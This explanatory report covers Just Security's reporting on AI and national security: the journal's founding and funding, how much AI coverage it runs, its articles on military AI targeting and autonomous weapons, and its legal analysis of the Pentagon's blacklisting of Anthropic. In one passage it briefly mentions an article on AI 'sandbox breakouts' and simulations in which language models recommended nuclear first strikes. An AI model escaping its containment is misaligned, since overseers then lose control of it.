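# Ryan Goodman and Just Security's coverage of AI and national security

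## What is Just Security, and who runs its AI coverage?

Just Security is an online journal of law and policy that covers national security, democracy, foreign policy and rights. Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University (NYU), founded it in 2013 with Steve Vladeck, then a law professor at American University. Goodman now edits it with Tess Bridgeman, a former White House lawyer. The journal publishes daily, is free to read and relies on unpaid experts, many of them former government lawyers, academics or human rights advocates. Artificial intelligence (AI) was a minor subject there until 2023. By November 2026 the editors had catalogued 187 articles and podcasts about it, ranging from military targeting to book bans.

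### Founding, readers and money

Just Security published its first posts on 23 September 2013. NYU Law's *New blog Just Security to launch, led by Ryan Goodman* listed the intended readers as government officials and legislators, foreign policy experts, and journalists who work on national security. Goodman wanted the site to offer them "rapid reactions to tough national security problems". That autumn, the problems were mostly drone strikes and mass surveillance. According to the editors' welcome post, on launch day Goodman wrote about whether the conflict with Al Qaeda counted as a war, the military lawyer Michael Schmitt wrote about myths of cyber war, and two scholars opened a debate on telephone metadata and the Fourth Amendment. The editors promised more such debates to give readers the best available argument from opposing sides. They also joked that a "human in the loop" ran their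 Twitter account. Lawyers use that phrase for a person who must approve an automated weapon's actions. In its early years, the site began covering autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action.

Lawfare, a well-known blog on the same subject, already existed, and Vladeck wrote for it. Vladeck (2013), in *Lawfare and Just Security*, played down any rivalry and described both sites as attempts to raise the level of debate. But in 2013 the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies gave NYU School of Law $250,000 over 24 months for "a credible and credentialed civil liberties blog" to serve as an alternative voice on national security. That blog was almost certainly Just Security. Atlantic Philanthropies' grant entry, *Center for Human Rights and Global Justice*, does not name the site, but ABA Journal's *Just Security* profile places the blog at that centre in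 its early years, Goodman co-chaired the centre, and Just Security lists the foundation among its supporters.

Goodman gives a milder account of the journal's purpose. In *Broadening the Conversation*, a 2022 profile published by NYU Law, Orey reports that Goodman saw the principal aim at the start as to "broaden the conversation" around national security. Jameel Jaffer, who had litigated targeted-killing and wiretapping cases for the American Civil Liberties Union, told Orey that people associated with the intelligence agencies, the military and its contractors had kept that conversation narrow. One way to broaden it was to publish people affected by American policy. Goodman leads a project at the NYU Global Institute for Advanced Study, *Just Security/Global Humanitarian Values and U.S. National Security*, that uses the journal to do this, with first-hand accounts from experts in places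 such as Somalia and Syria.

It is harder to establish whether officials pay attention to the site. Goodman told Orey that congressional staff had thanked the editors and that members of Congress had drawn on the site's work when questioning the executive branch. Orey is NYU Law's public affairs director, and several of the people who praise the site in the profile also write for it. These accounts therefore come from people friendly to the site, though they include a United Nations special rapporteur and a former senior State Department official.

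Today Just Security thanks Craig Newmark Philanthropies, Open Society Foundations, Atlantic Philanthropies, NYU's Global Institute for Advanced Study, NYU School of Law and individual donors. The list includes no AI company. The site has no paywall or advertisements. According to Just Security's *Meet the Moment* appeal, guest authors and the board of editors all work pro bono, and donations pay for staff, production and distribution. Just Security also offers paid subscriptions on Substack, which Goodman and Bridgeman say help keep the material free for everyone else. Unpaid authors usually work elsewhere, and when they write about AI, their employers may well have a stake in the policy they discuss.

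### Who decides what appears

Goodman holds an endowed chair at NYU School of Law and co-directs its Reiss Center on Law and Security, which has housed Just Security since 2018. Before coming to NYU, Goodman held a chair in human rights and humanitarian law at Harvard, and in 2015–16 was special counsel to the Defense Department's general counsel, the department's chief lawyer. Just Security's *Ryan Goodman* page lists areas of expertise ranging from democracy to the law of armed conflict, but does not list AI.

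Bridgeman replaced Vladeck as co-editor-in-chief in 2020, and Vladeck announced in a farewell note on Just Security that he was becoming an executive editor. According to Just Security's *Tess Bridgeman* page, she had been deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, under President Obama. Both editors-in-chief therefore came to AI after advising on security as government lawyers.

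Below them, Just Security's *Masthead* of September 2026 lists a managing editor, a Washington senior editor, a legal editor, several kinds of fellow, a group of executive editors, a board of editors and a large student staff. The title "executive editor" can mislead, because it typically refers to a regular contributor with a job elsewhere. When Orey described the staff in 2022, the managing editor and the Washington editor held the two full-time posts under the editors-in-chief.

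The contributing editors' main role in the AI coverage is to write some of it. Harold Koh, a founding editor and once the State Department's top lawyer, co-wrote two of the AI articles of 2026. Schmitt, whom Goodman and Vladeck signed up as a contributor for the launch, co-wrote three that year on attacks on data centres. Brian Egan, who sits on the board, analysed an export-control order against the AI company Anthropic. All of them made their names in older fields of security law and later came to AI as a new set of facts.

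Fellows do much of the daily work. In its call for 2025–26 postgraduate legal fellows, Just Security invited recent law graduates to develop a topic of their own and suggested AI and emerging technologies, among others. Each fellow follows news on the topic, recruits authors, edits their drafts and writes short pieces. Fellows must also find outside funding, with the editors' help, so how closely the journal follows AI in a given year depends partly on whether a fellow can raise the money.

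### The AI Initiative and its director

On 6 January 2025, the two editors-in-chief, Bridgeman and Goodman (2025), formalized the site's AI coverage in *Announcing Just Security’s Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative*, naming Brianna Rosen as the initiative's first director. Rosen had joined Just Security in 2021 after a decade in the US civil service, part of it at the National Security Council, and had introduced the site's 2023 symposium on AI governance. The initiative (AIET) was to study how fast-moving technology affects security, democracy, foreign policy and rights, all subjects the journal already covered. The editors also promised a speaker series with the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government to bring technologists and policymakers together.

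The series that followed was very probably the Global Tech Policy Seminar Series of the Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy, which Rosen co-directed with Ciaran Martin and which lists Just Security as its funder. Five of the eight speakers scheduled for 2025 had built their careers in cybersecurity, including the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Jen Easterly, who had recently led the equivalent American agency. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security work, was the only speaker from a company that builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Open Philanthropy, a foundation known for supporting work on AI risk, funded the Oxford programme's research on protecting advanced AI systems from theft.

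Rosen no longer runs the Initiative. The *Brianna Rosen* page at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, lists Rosen as its research director for frontier security and the AIET directorship as a past role. By July 2026, Just Security's *Brianna Rosen* page gave only the title of executive editor. The September masthead lists no director for the Initiative, so the post has either lapsed or is vacant. The only person on the masthead with AI in a job title is Clara Apt, who compiles the journal's AI archive with Rosen. Just Security's *Clara Apt* page describes Apt as a "Junior Emerging Tech and AI Fellow" who is also studying for a master's degree at Johns Hopkins University. Decisions about AI coverage therefore appear to have returned to the general editors, with support from a junior specialist.

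### What a contributor has to do

Much of the articles' style follows from Just Security's submission rules. The site asks for complete drafts, not pitches, and wants each one exclusively. Most articles run from 1,200 to 2,500 words, averaging 1,500, and the editors advise against going longer. They want the conclusion in the opening paragraph, hyperlinks instead of footnotes, little jargon and, "whenever possible", solutions. An author writing 1,500 words for a busy congressional aide will tend to pick one development and recommend something. Many of the AI headlines contain such recommendations, such as "Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models", published on 3 August 2026, and "Test, Standardize, Restrict: A U.S. Policy for Chinese AI Models", published two weeks later by a different author.

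Pairs like that one are a reason to take the site's disclaimer seriously. The editors say that each article expresses only its author's personal views, not their own or those of anyone's employer. So no single article on AI can be taken as the position of Just Security or of Goodman. The editors do choose whom to invite, which drafts to accept and how to group the articles.

Authors who write about a lawsuit they have had a part in, or about their own organisation's report, must also disclose this in the article or in an editor's note. All authors must tell the editors about any other possible conflict of interest.

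The rules as updated in September 2026 also cover the use of AI in writing: "Submissions must be written by the author, not AI." Disclosing AI writing does not excuse it. Authors may use AI for research or to handle large data sets if they check the results independently and report any substantial use. The editors do not mention detection software. In their experience, the clearest sign of AI writing is a draft that seems coherent at first but "breaks down under editing or source-checking", and an author who repeatedly sends such drafts may face automatic rejection. This test is more likely to catch bad AI writing than good AI writing, but it is relevant to what the editors say they value, an author's own expertise and judgement.

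### Counting the coverage

The best measure of the subject's growth is the AI archive, Just Security's running catalogue of its articles on AI. The figures below count each entry in the archive as of 29 November 2026 once, including podcasts and interviews, under the year printed beside it. The table corrects two misprinted years, "2024" for a podcast on the Paris summit of February 2025 and "224" for an article. The archive has six blocks, each ordered from newest to oldest. The first deals mainly with regulation, summits and national AI strategies, and the second with war, intelligence and technological rivalry. The other four, which the table combines, cover elections and democratic government, surveillance and borders, online content, and a mix of other subjects.

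| Year | All entries | Regulation and strategy | War, intelligence and rivalry | Other four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 2022 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 23 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 2024 | 32 | 15 | 6 | 11 |
| 2025 | 38 | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| 2026 (to 2 November) | 76 | 22 | 31 | 23 |
| Total | 187 | 75 | 58 | 54 |

There were exactly twice as many entries in ten months of 2026 as in all of 2025. The early counts are small, and five of the twelve entries for 2021 come from one series by Corin Stone on AI in the US intelligence agencies. The number of entries first jumped in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, when the White House issued an executive order on AI and the Senate held hearings.

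The second jump, a doubling, looks more like a response to events than a result of the AIET Initiative. In 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk (a finding that a supplier endangers national security), wartime attacks hit data centres, and Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm. Each of these drew several articles. In 2025, the Initiative's first year, the total rose by only six. Rosen appears in 14 entries as author, interviewer or guest, more than anyone else, but the last dates from July 2025. Rosen may have kept recruiting authors after that, which bylines would not show.

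Some of the second block's increase, from 6 entries to 31, comes from how articles were filed. A June 2025 article on President Trump's AI deals in the Gulf is in the first block, while an August 2026 article on the Gulf's AI industry, with two of the same authors, is in the second. Articles on chip exports have also moved from the first block to the second. But the second block's new entries on targeting, civilian protection and attacks on data centres are clearly about war.

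The archive also omits the early posts on autonomous weapons, because it starts in August 2020, and the editors add new articles with some delay. Other counts on the site are larger because they use looser criteria. In November 2026, Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* tag returned 396 items, including a collection on the US midterm elections and an article about the online supporters of Brazil's president, Lula. The *AI & Emerging Technology* heading, which also covers cyber operations, spyware and quantum computing, had 1,278 items, and a narrower listing under it had 206. The archive's 187 is the most reliable count of articles that are really about AI, though it is probably a little low.

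Goodman co-wrote one of the 187, a March 2026 article with the former prosecutor Andrew Weissmann on AI and Section 702, the US law that allows warrantless collection of foreigners' communications abroad. Bridgeman's name appears on two, and Faiza Patel's on eleven. Patel writes mostly about surveillance and the government's own use of AI.

### The subject as the editors teach it

In August 2026 the editors also organized the material for classroom use. Their "In Focus" syllabus supplements give law professors a short reading list on a narrow topic. AI was one of five topics. The other four were armed conflicts or government operations: the war in Ukraine, the conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States, US strikes on suspected drug traffickers, and immigration enforcement in Minnesota and other states. Just Security's AI supplement, *Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology,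 and National Security* (2026), contains 29 numbered readings under five headings.

| Heading in the syllabus | Readings | Also in the AI archive |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI, Autonomous Systems, and the Laws of War | 8 | 6 |
| AI, Counterterrorism, and International Institutions | 2 | 2 |
| AI, Diplomacy, and Great-Power Technology Competition | 6 | 3 |
| Technology Corporations and National Security | 6 | 5 |
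| National Security and Cyber Strategies | 7 | 2 |

More than a third of the readings come from outside the AI archive and cover topics such as nuclear technology, Taiwan's regulation of online platforms and American withdrawal from international cyber bodies. The editors are teaching AI as one of several technologies that put pressure on security law, much as the name of the AIET Initiative suggests. War is the first heading and has the most readings. AI companies have their own heading, and half of the readings under it concern the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department.

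The list has no heading for the safety of frontier AI, and it omits all three articles the site had published by August on Mythos and what governments should do about models of that kind. This is only weak evidence of indifference, because a supplement for national security courses has to be selective and the editors published a separate series in 2026 on accountability for AI harms. The omission of surveillance is odder, since it was one of the journal's founding subjects. The list has eight readings on the law of war but none devoted to domestic surveillance. It leaves out Goodman and Weissmann's article on Section 702 and two articles that Patel published in July 2026 on intelligence surveillance and commercially purchased data.

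## How has Just Security covered AI in war?

Just Security has covered AI in war since its first months, beginning with autonomous weapons and the diplomatic talks about them. From 2023 its writers turned to software that helps people choose targets, and in 2026 to attacks on the data centres that AI depends on. Most of these writers ask how the existing law of armed conflict, the international rules on how wars may be fought, applies to the new technology, and who is responsible when civilians die.

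### The Geneva talks, 2013–2017

Just Security's tag page *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* lists the early posts missing from the AI archive. The oldest are short news items. One reported that scientists from 37 countries had called for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons. Another reported that the 117 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, had agreed to hold the first intergovernmental meeting on autonomous weapons.

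For the next four years, the posts mainly covered those meetings in Geneva. Sarah Knuckey and Bonnie Docherty reported on the first one, in May 2014. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote a two-part guest post on human control over the use of force. According to a December 2016 post, the main result of that month's review conference was a new group of government experts, due to meet for ten days in 2017. The post's headline called regulation "unlikely".

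Just Security published little on autonomous weapons in the years after the 2017 talks. The tag page lists no article devoted to them between November 2017 and September 2020, when "An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons" appeared. The AI archive also omits that article and two from 2023, so it undercounts the coverage of war even within its stated date range.

There is no sign that Goodman has written on autonomous weapons. His one entry in the archive is about surveillance. The archive is not enough to rule out that he wrote on autonomous weapons in 2013–2017, but the known pieces from those years are by other people.

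### Ban or regulate?

Two articles from 2015 show how widely the site's early authors disagreed. In May, Just Security's *US Needs to Stop Tiptoeing Around the "Killer Robots" Threat* (2015) urged Washington to back a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, was the first detailed national policy on such weapons, but it neither encouraged nor prohibited their development. At the April 2015 talks, only the US and Israel wanted to keep the option of acquiring them, and only they spoke of possible benefits. Other governments favoured more transparency and national legal reviews of new weapons. The article argued that reviews help but leave each state to police itself.

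Schmitt (2015) argued against a ban that August in *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Might be Smarter Than Banning Them*, a reply to an open letter from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and more than 1,000 researchers. He argued that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful. A machine that attacks any human it finds in a city would be unlawful, but one that attacks warships when no civilian vessels are near would not. He added that the law already requires commanders to use the feasible weapon that harms civilians least, if the military advantage is similar. If that weapon is autonomous, they must use it, and a ban would prevent them from doing so.

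Schmitt also worried that the longer a weapon roams after launch, the less reliable its original instructions become. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and that advantage changes as a battle develops. Schmitt had also asked an expert whether a learning system might work out that killing everyone was more efficient than picking out lawful targets. The expert thought this impossible for the foreseeable future but could not rule it out as the technology improved, which gave Schmitt "great pause".

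Both articles use landmines as their precedent. The May article notes that President Clinton called for the mines' eventual elimination, but that the US then refused to join the 1997 treaty banning them. Schmitt points to an older agreement that limits how long mines may stay active, which states unwilling to give up mines could still accept. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether the states that actually fight wars would sign a ban. The May article's own account of American and Israeli resistance supports Schmitt's doubts. The diplomacy was still going on eleven years later, in August 2026, when Just Security ran Jessica Thibodeau's guide to another "pivotal" meeting on autonomous weapons.

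### From weapons to target lists

*Unhuman Killings* (Rosen, 2023) described Gospel, an Israeli military system that drew attention in Gaza. Gospel searches intercepted communications, satellite images, drone video and other intelligence for possible targets, but it does not fire weapons. A former head of the Israeli military said an AI system it used in 2021 had produced 100 targets a day, whereas the military had once produced 50 a year. The military reported more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 440 a day.

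Rosen argued that this speed and volume endanger civilians even when a person approves each strike. Israel used to run out of targets in Gaza, but AI let it go after junior fighters who had not previously been worth the effort. Reviewers had less time for each case and were prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. The military had also kept no records of targets that analysts examined and rejected, so the algorithms were trained on plenty of examples of militants but none of people wrongly suspected. The treaty on autonomous weapons that the UN secretary-general wanted by 2026 would probably not cover Gospel, which is neither fully autonomous nor a weapon.

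The evidence that AI raised the death toll was circumstantial. Rosen acknowledged other explanations, including looser targeting rules, larger bombs, Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians and a US estimate that nearly half of Israel's munitions were unguided. Outsiders could not measure Gospel's error rate. Rosen ended with 12 questions for Israel, including what that rate was and how long operators spent checking each target.

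By 2026 the same concern applied to the United States. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) looked at the wider use of AI in targeting, while much of the public debate was still about autonomous weapons, which Anthropic had refused to let its models power. The US military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, ten times what it could have processed before it had the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. In early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Those tests are old and may be a poor guide to the current version.

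Just Security's *Sarah Wilbanks* page lists Wilbanks as a fellow at the Center for Civilians in Conflict. She and Chappell compared six Senate bills on military AI. Nearly all of the bills rely on human control as the main safeguard, but none fully defines it. They do not specify how much time or information a person needs for their approval to be meaningful. Wilbanks and Chappell note that nobody had publicly attributed the war's worst known case, a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, to an AI error. The latest reporting was that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

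### The summits on responsible military AI

Governments have also discussed these tools at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first was in The Hague in 2023, the second in Seoul in 2024 and the third in early 2026. Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury previewed the second and third for Just Security, and in July 2026 they described military AI diplomacy as "at a crossroad".

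Just Security's own people took part in panels in Seoul. *Rethinking Responsible Use of Military AI* (Rosen and Bridgeman, 2024) only briefly introduces videos of those panels. According to the Carnegie Council (2024), which co-sponsored one of them, Bridgeman said that responsible AI principles "can create efficiency, effectiveness, and legitimacy". Paul Lyons, a former navy captain on the same panel, said there was also an innovation race, and that whoever moved first would set the values.

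Rosen gave a fuller account in Just Security's podcast *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024). About two thirds of the governments present endorsed the summit's "blueprint for action", and roughly 30 did not. China, Russia and Israel all declined, though China had endorsed the previous year's text. Rosen found the refusals disappointing because the principles were "quite banal": human control, accountability and respect for international law. Rosen also thought the debate had focused for too long on banning or regulating weapons, and too little on targeting software and AI's effects on relations between states. Rosen wanted governments to publish redacted versions of their policies and legal reviews, and to agree on what the law requires in particular cases.

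Zena Assaad's "Artificial Urgency", published in March 2026, critically examined AI hype at the third summit. Rosen had already complained in Seoul about people who overhyped the technology or generalised about its risks. Hype matters to a legal debate because officials who believe they are falling behind have a reason to buy the technology before they write rules for it.

### A legal argument about protected emblems

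In *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, Loftus (2026) builds a legal case on one narrow failure. Loftus starts from Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians and to take feasible precautions before they attack. The United States has never ratified the protocol, so the argument against it has to rest on the customary version of the rule, which Loftus also invokes.

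International law gives special protection to people and objects that carry the red cross, red crescent or red crystal, and intentionally attacking them is a war crime. It also protects relief workers, many of whom carry the logo of the UN or a charity instead.

The next claim is that developers train targeting algorithms mainly to detect threats, using mostly combat data. The emblems appear to be missing from that data, or the models treat them as background noise. An aid convoy can look a lot like a military one, with armoured vehicles, secure compounds, heavy communications traffic and regular contact with armed groups. An algorithm that cannot recognise the emblem may therefore propose the convoy as a target.

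The Defense Department doesn't specifically require its algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers, and it has no standard for measuring whether they do. Loftus proposes a pass/fail test, which a system fails if it recommends a strike where a protected emblem is present. The department could introduce such a test now, so the precaution is feasible and omitting it breaches the duty. Loftus also wants commanders to certify before deployment that a system accounts for local aid groups, and Congress to make the department disclose which algorithms contributed to any civilian harm.

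Loftus's argument is most open to challenge where it extends Article 57's detailed duties from those who plan or decide on an attack to officials who wrote a testing policy long before. A government lawyer could reply that a commander who verifies the target by other means has done enough. The opening examples also fit the proposed emblem test badly. In Kabul in 2021 and in Lebanon in 2023, missiles hit civilian cars after people had loaded water jugs into them. Loftus suspects that algorithms trained to spot car bombs may have been involved, but admits that this is impossible to know, and it isn't clear that an emblem test would have prevented either strike. The World Central Kitchen convoy that Israel struck in 2024 was visibly marked, but a charity's logo is not one of the three protected emblems. These cases better support testing how algorithms identify civilians in general, which Senator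 Adam Schiff's bill would require.

The policy behind Loftus's argument was changing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had asked how a new version of Directive 3000.09 would guard against the risks of AI targeting recommendations. A House defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. An analyst called this a "big change" in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The bill would close much the same gap in American policy that Rosen had found in the proposed treaty.

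### Data centres as targets

Attacks hit AI infrastructure in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine in 2026. In *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, Hall (2026) called them a new front in war. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt published a legal analysis of Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres on 12 March.

Under the long-standing test set out in Schmitt's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026), civilian infrastructure becomes a military objective only if it effectively contributes to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. This test is hard to apply to data centres because one building can serve banks, hospitals and an army at once. A separate analysis of the same strikes, ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), argues that a centre that sustains military intelligence or AI-enabled targeting could well be a lawful target, subject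 to proportionality and precautions. But the public record did not establish that the Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were doing this, and Article 57 does not allow an attacker to strike before checking.

The site published two more pieces on the subject in October. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, focused on the defender, whose peacetime choices about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians in war. Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examined four legal questions raised by Russian and Ukrainian attacks.

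### Questions for Congress

Just Security often presents its concerns as lists of questions for officials. It did this after the Kabul strike in *We Drafted Questions to Investigate U.S. August 29 Drone Strike in Kabul*, and in September 2026 the editors gathered such articles in Just Security's *Collection* (2026). On 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out in *Questions for Congress* what legislators should ask Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

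Four days earlier, Wilkinson (2026) had reported in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that the senior minority members of two House committees wanted a closed-door briefing on matters such as vendor contracts and the retention of AI-related documents. In a July letter, Crow and Warren (2026) had cited an inspector general's finding that the department no longer had the "personnel and capabilities" to meet its legal duties on civilian harm. If so, officials may lack the staff to answer some of the House members' questions well.

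### Is the legal framing too narrow?

Critics of this approach object to starting with law. Legal analysis of single strikes does not consider the consequences of losing a war. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, complains that discussions of military AI governance "myopically tend to start at law", and questions whether a government should hold itself to stricter standards when AI could give its adversaries a decisive advantage. Discussing the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm, the retired general David Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, that a targeting system designed for counterinsurgency would be unlikely to work against China.

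Just Security has published answers, though they are a minority of its war coverage. Schmitt argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons could spare civilians, and Bridgeman claimed in Seoul that responsible use makes a military more effective. On technical dangers, Rosen warned that language models had recommended nuclear first strikes in simulations, and that a state might one day use an AI prediction to justify a war of self-defence months in advance. More recently, the site has run an article on "sandbox breakouts", in which an AI system escapes the environment meant to contain it. According to the site's *Emerging technology* page, the article's premise is that advanced AI has become a strategic national asset.

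The criticism is more justified about benefits than about dangers. Wilbanks and Chappell grant that AI may reduce civilian harm but set the possibility aside, and Loftus considers only how algorithms fail. Neither article can show whether a given system is worse for civilians than the people it assists or replaces. Schmitt wanted that comparison made for each weapon and situation. Elissa Slotkin's 2026 Senate bill would require the Pentagon to make it for AI systems used in applying force, by demonstrating that their error rates are no higher than those of trained human operators.

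## What did Goodman and Just Security argue about Anthropic, the Pentagon and surveillance?

In early 2026 the Defense Department tried to blacklist Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Bridgeman, Koh and others argued in Just Security that the blacklisting was unlawful, and courts have since split on whether it was. Goodman focused more on surveillance. He and Andrew Weissmann, a former FBI general counsel, asked what the government meant to do with AI and Americans' data while Congress was deciding whether to renew Section 702.

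### The dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's contract terms for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

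In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the second assumed that Claude was essential to national security.

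Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on X, adding that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The company received the formal letter on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

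Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had invoked two supply chain laws, as Lawfare explained in its live coverage. In California, it challenged the designation under a 2010 procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, along with Trump's order and the ban on contractors. In Washington, it challenged a parallel exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in California on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers by ordinary means. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law on 8 April.

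### What the designation could lawfully do

On 2 March, before the formal letter arrived, Bridgeman explained in Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* that Hegseth's announcement could lawfully achieve little. Bridgeman presumed Hegseth was relying on § 3252, which lets the secretary keep a risky supplier out of contracts for national security systems, the computer systems used for intelligence, codes, military command and weapons. The secretary can stop the supplier from winning such a contract or tell another contractor not to use that supplier on one. The law does not cover routine systems such as payroll and logistics.

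Section 3252 does not restrict the rest of a contractor's business. A company that builds missiles could still use Claude in its own offices, or even invest in Anthropic. Bridgeman contrasted this with a broader sanction that Congress wrote into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. That provision stops the government from dealing with any company that uses certain Chinese telecoms equipment.

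This argument did best in court. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors, and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it literally. Lin replied that Hegseth had declared the order effective immediately and had never withdrawn it. Over a hundred business customers had already contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions.

Bridgeman also doubted that Anthropic met the definition of a supply chain risk, which is the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over terms of use, and Hegseth planned to keep Claude running on military systems for up to six months, which few officials would do if they suspected the company of sabotage. Bridgeman set aside the question of Hegseth's motives.

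### Was it punishment?

Koh and co-authors discussed those motives on 6 March in Just Security's *The War on Anthropic*. They saw the designation as the latest in a series of reprisals that the administration had presented as national security measures, following those against law firms, universities and news organisations. Like Bridgeman, they argued that refusing to sell a product for certain uses is not sabotage. They added that Hegseth had skipped the steps the law requires, including a neutral assessment and a finding that no less intrusive measure would work.

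Michael set out the government's answer in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto", and that the Pentagon would be relying on a black box controlled by a hostile company, which might disable or alter Claude during a war. Most of the technical case failed in the lawsuit. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model.

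The department's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic not to tamper with its models, because the company had criticised the department in the press and one of its executives had reportedly questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Lin found no evidence that open disagreement would lead to secret sabotage. The record also contained no discussion of less intrusive measures beyond a statement that none were available.

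Koh and co-authors began their constitutional argument with the First Amendment. They wrote that the government may turn down a supplier whose conditions it dislikes, but may not use security powers to punish the supplier for its views. The government replied that a position in a contract negotiation is not protected speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. It also pointed out that it had kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements.

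Lin rejected all of this. The same restrictions had been in force for two years while the government praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Hegseth's own post attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology". Lin thought the continued negotiations showed that the department would have quietly made a deal once it had publicly punished Anthropic.

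The article's most ambitious argument concerns bills of attainder, which are laws that declare a particular person guilty and punish them without a trial. The Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing them. Koh and co-authors reasoned that if Congress and the president cannot do this together, the president cannot do it alone, and that even English kings had needed Parliament's consent. But the clause restrains legislatures, and Hegseth's order was not legislation. Anthropic did not bring an attainder claim in California, though it did claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and lost on that point.

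On 23 March Chris Rogers added an article on "protective AI" to the site's coverage of the dispute.

### The courts disagree

On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, gave the best short statement of the opposing view the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful uses of it.

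Four weeks later, the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government. It found that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a national security risk under the 2018 Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Both had signalled their reasoning at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas said the model was still unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". At the same hearing, Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "spectacular overreach".

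Every large language model is somewhat unpredictable, but the two courts drew opposite conclusions from this. Lin concluded that it could not justify singling out Anthropic. Katsas and Rao suggested at the hearing that an unpredictable product from a supplier the government distrusts is reason enough to worry. Under their approach, the government needs much less evidence about what Anthropic would do.

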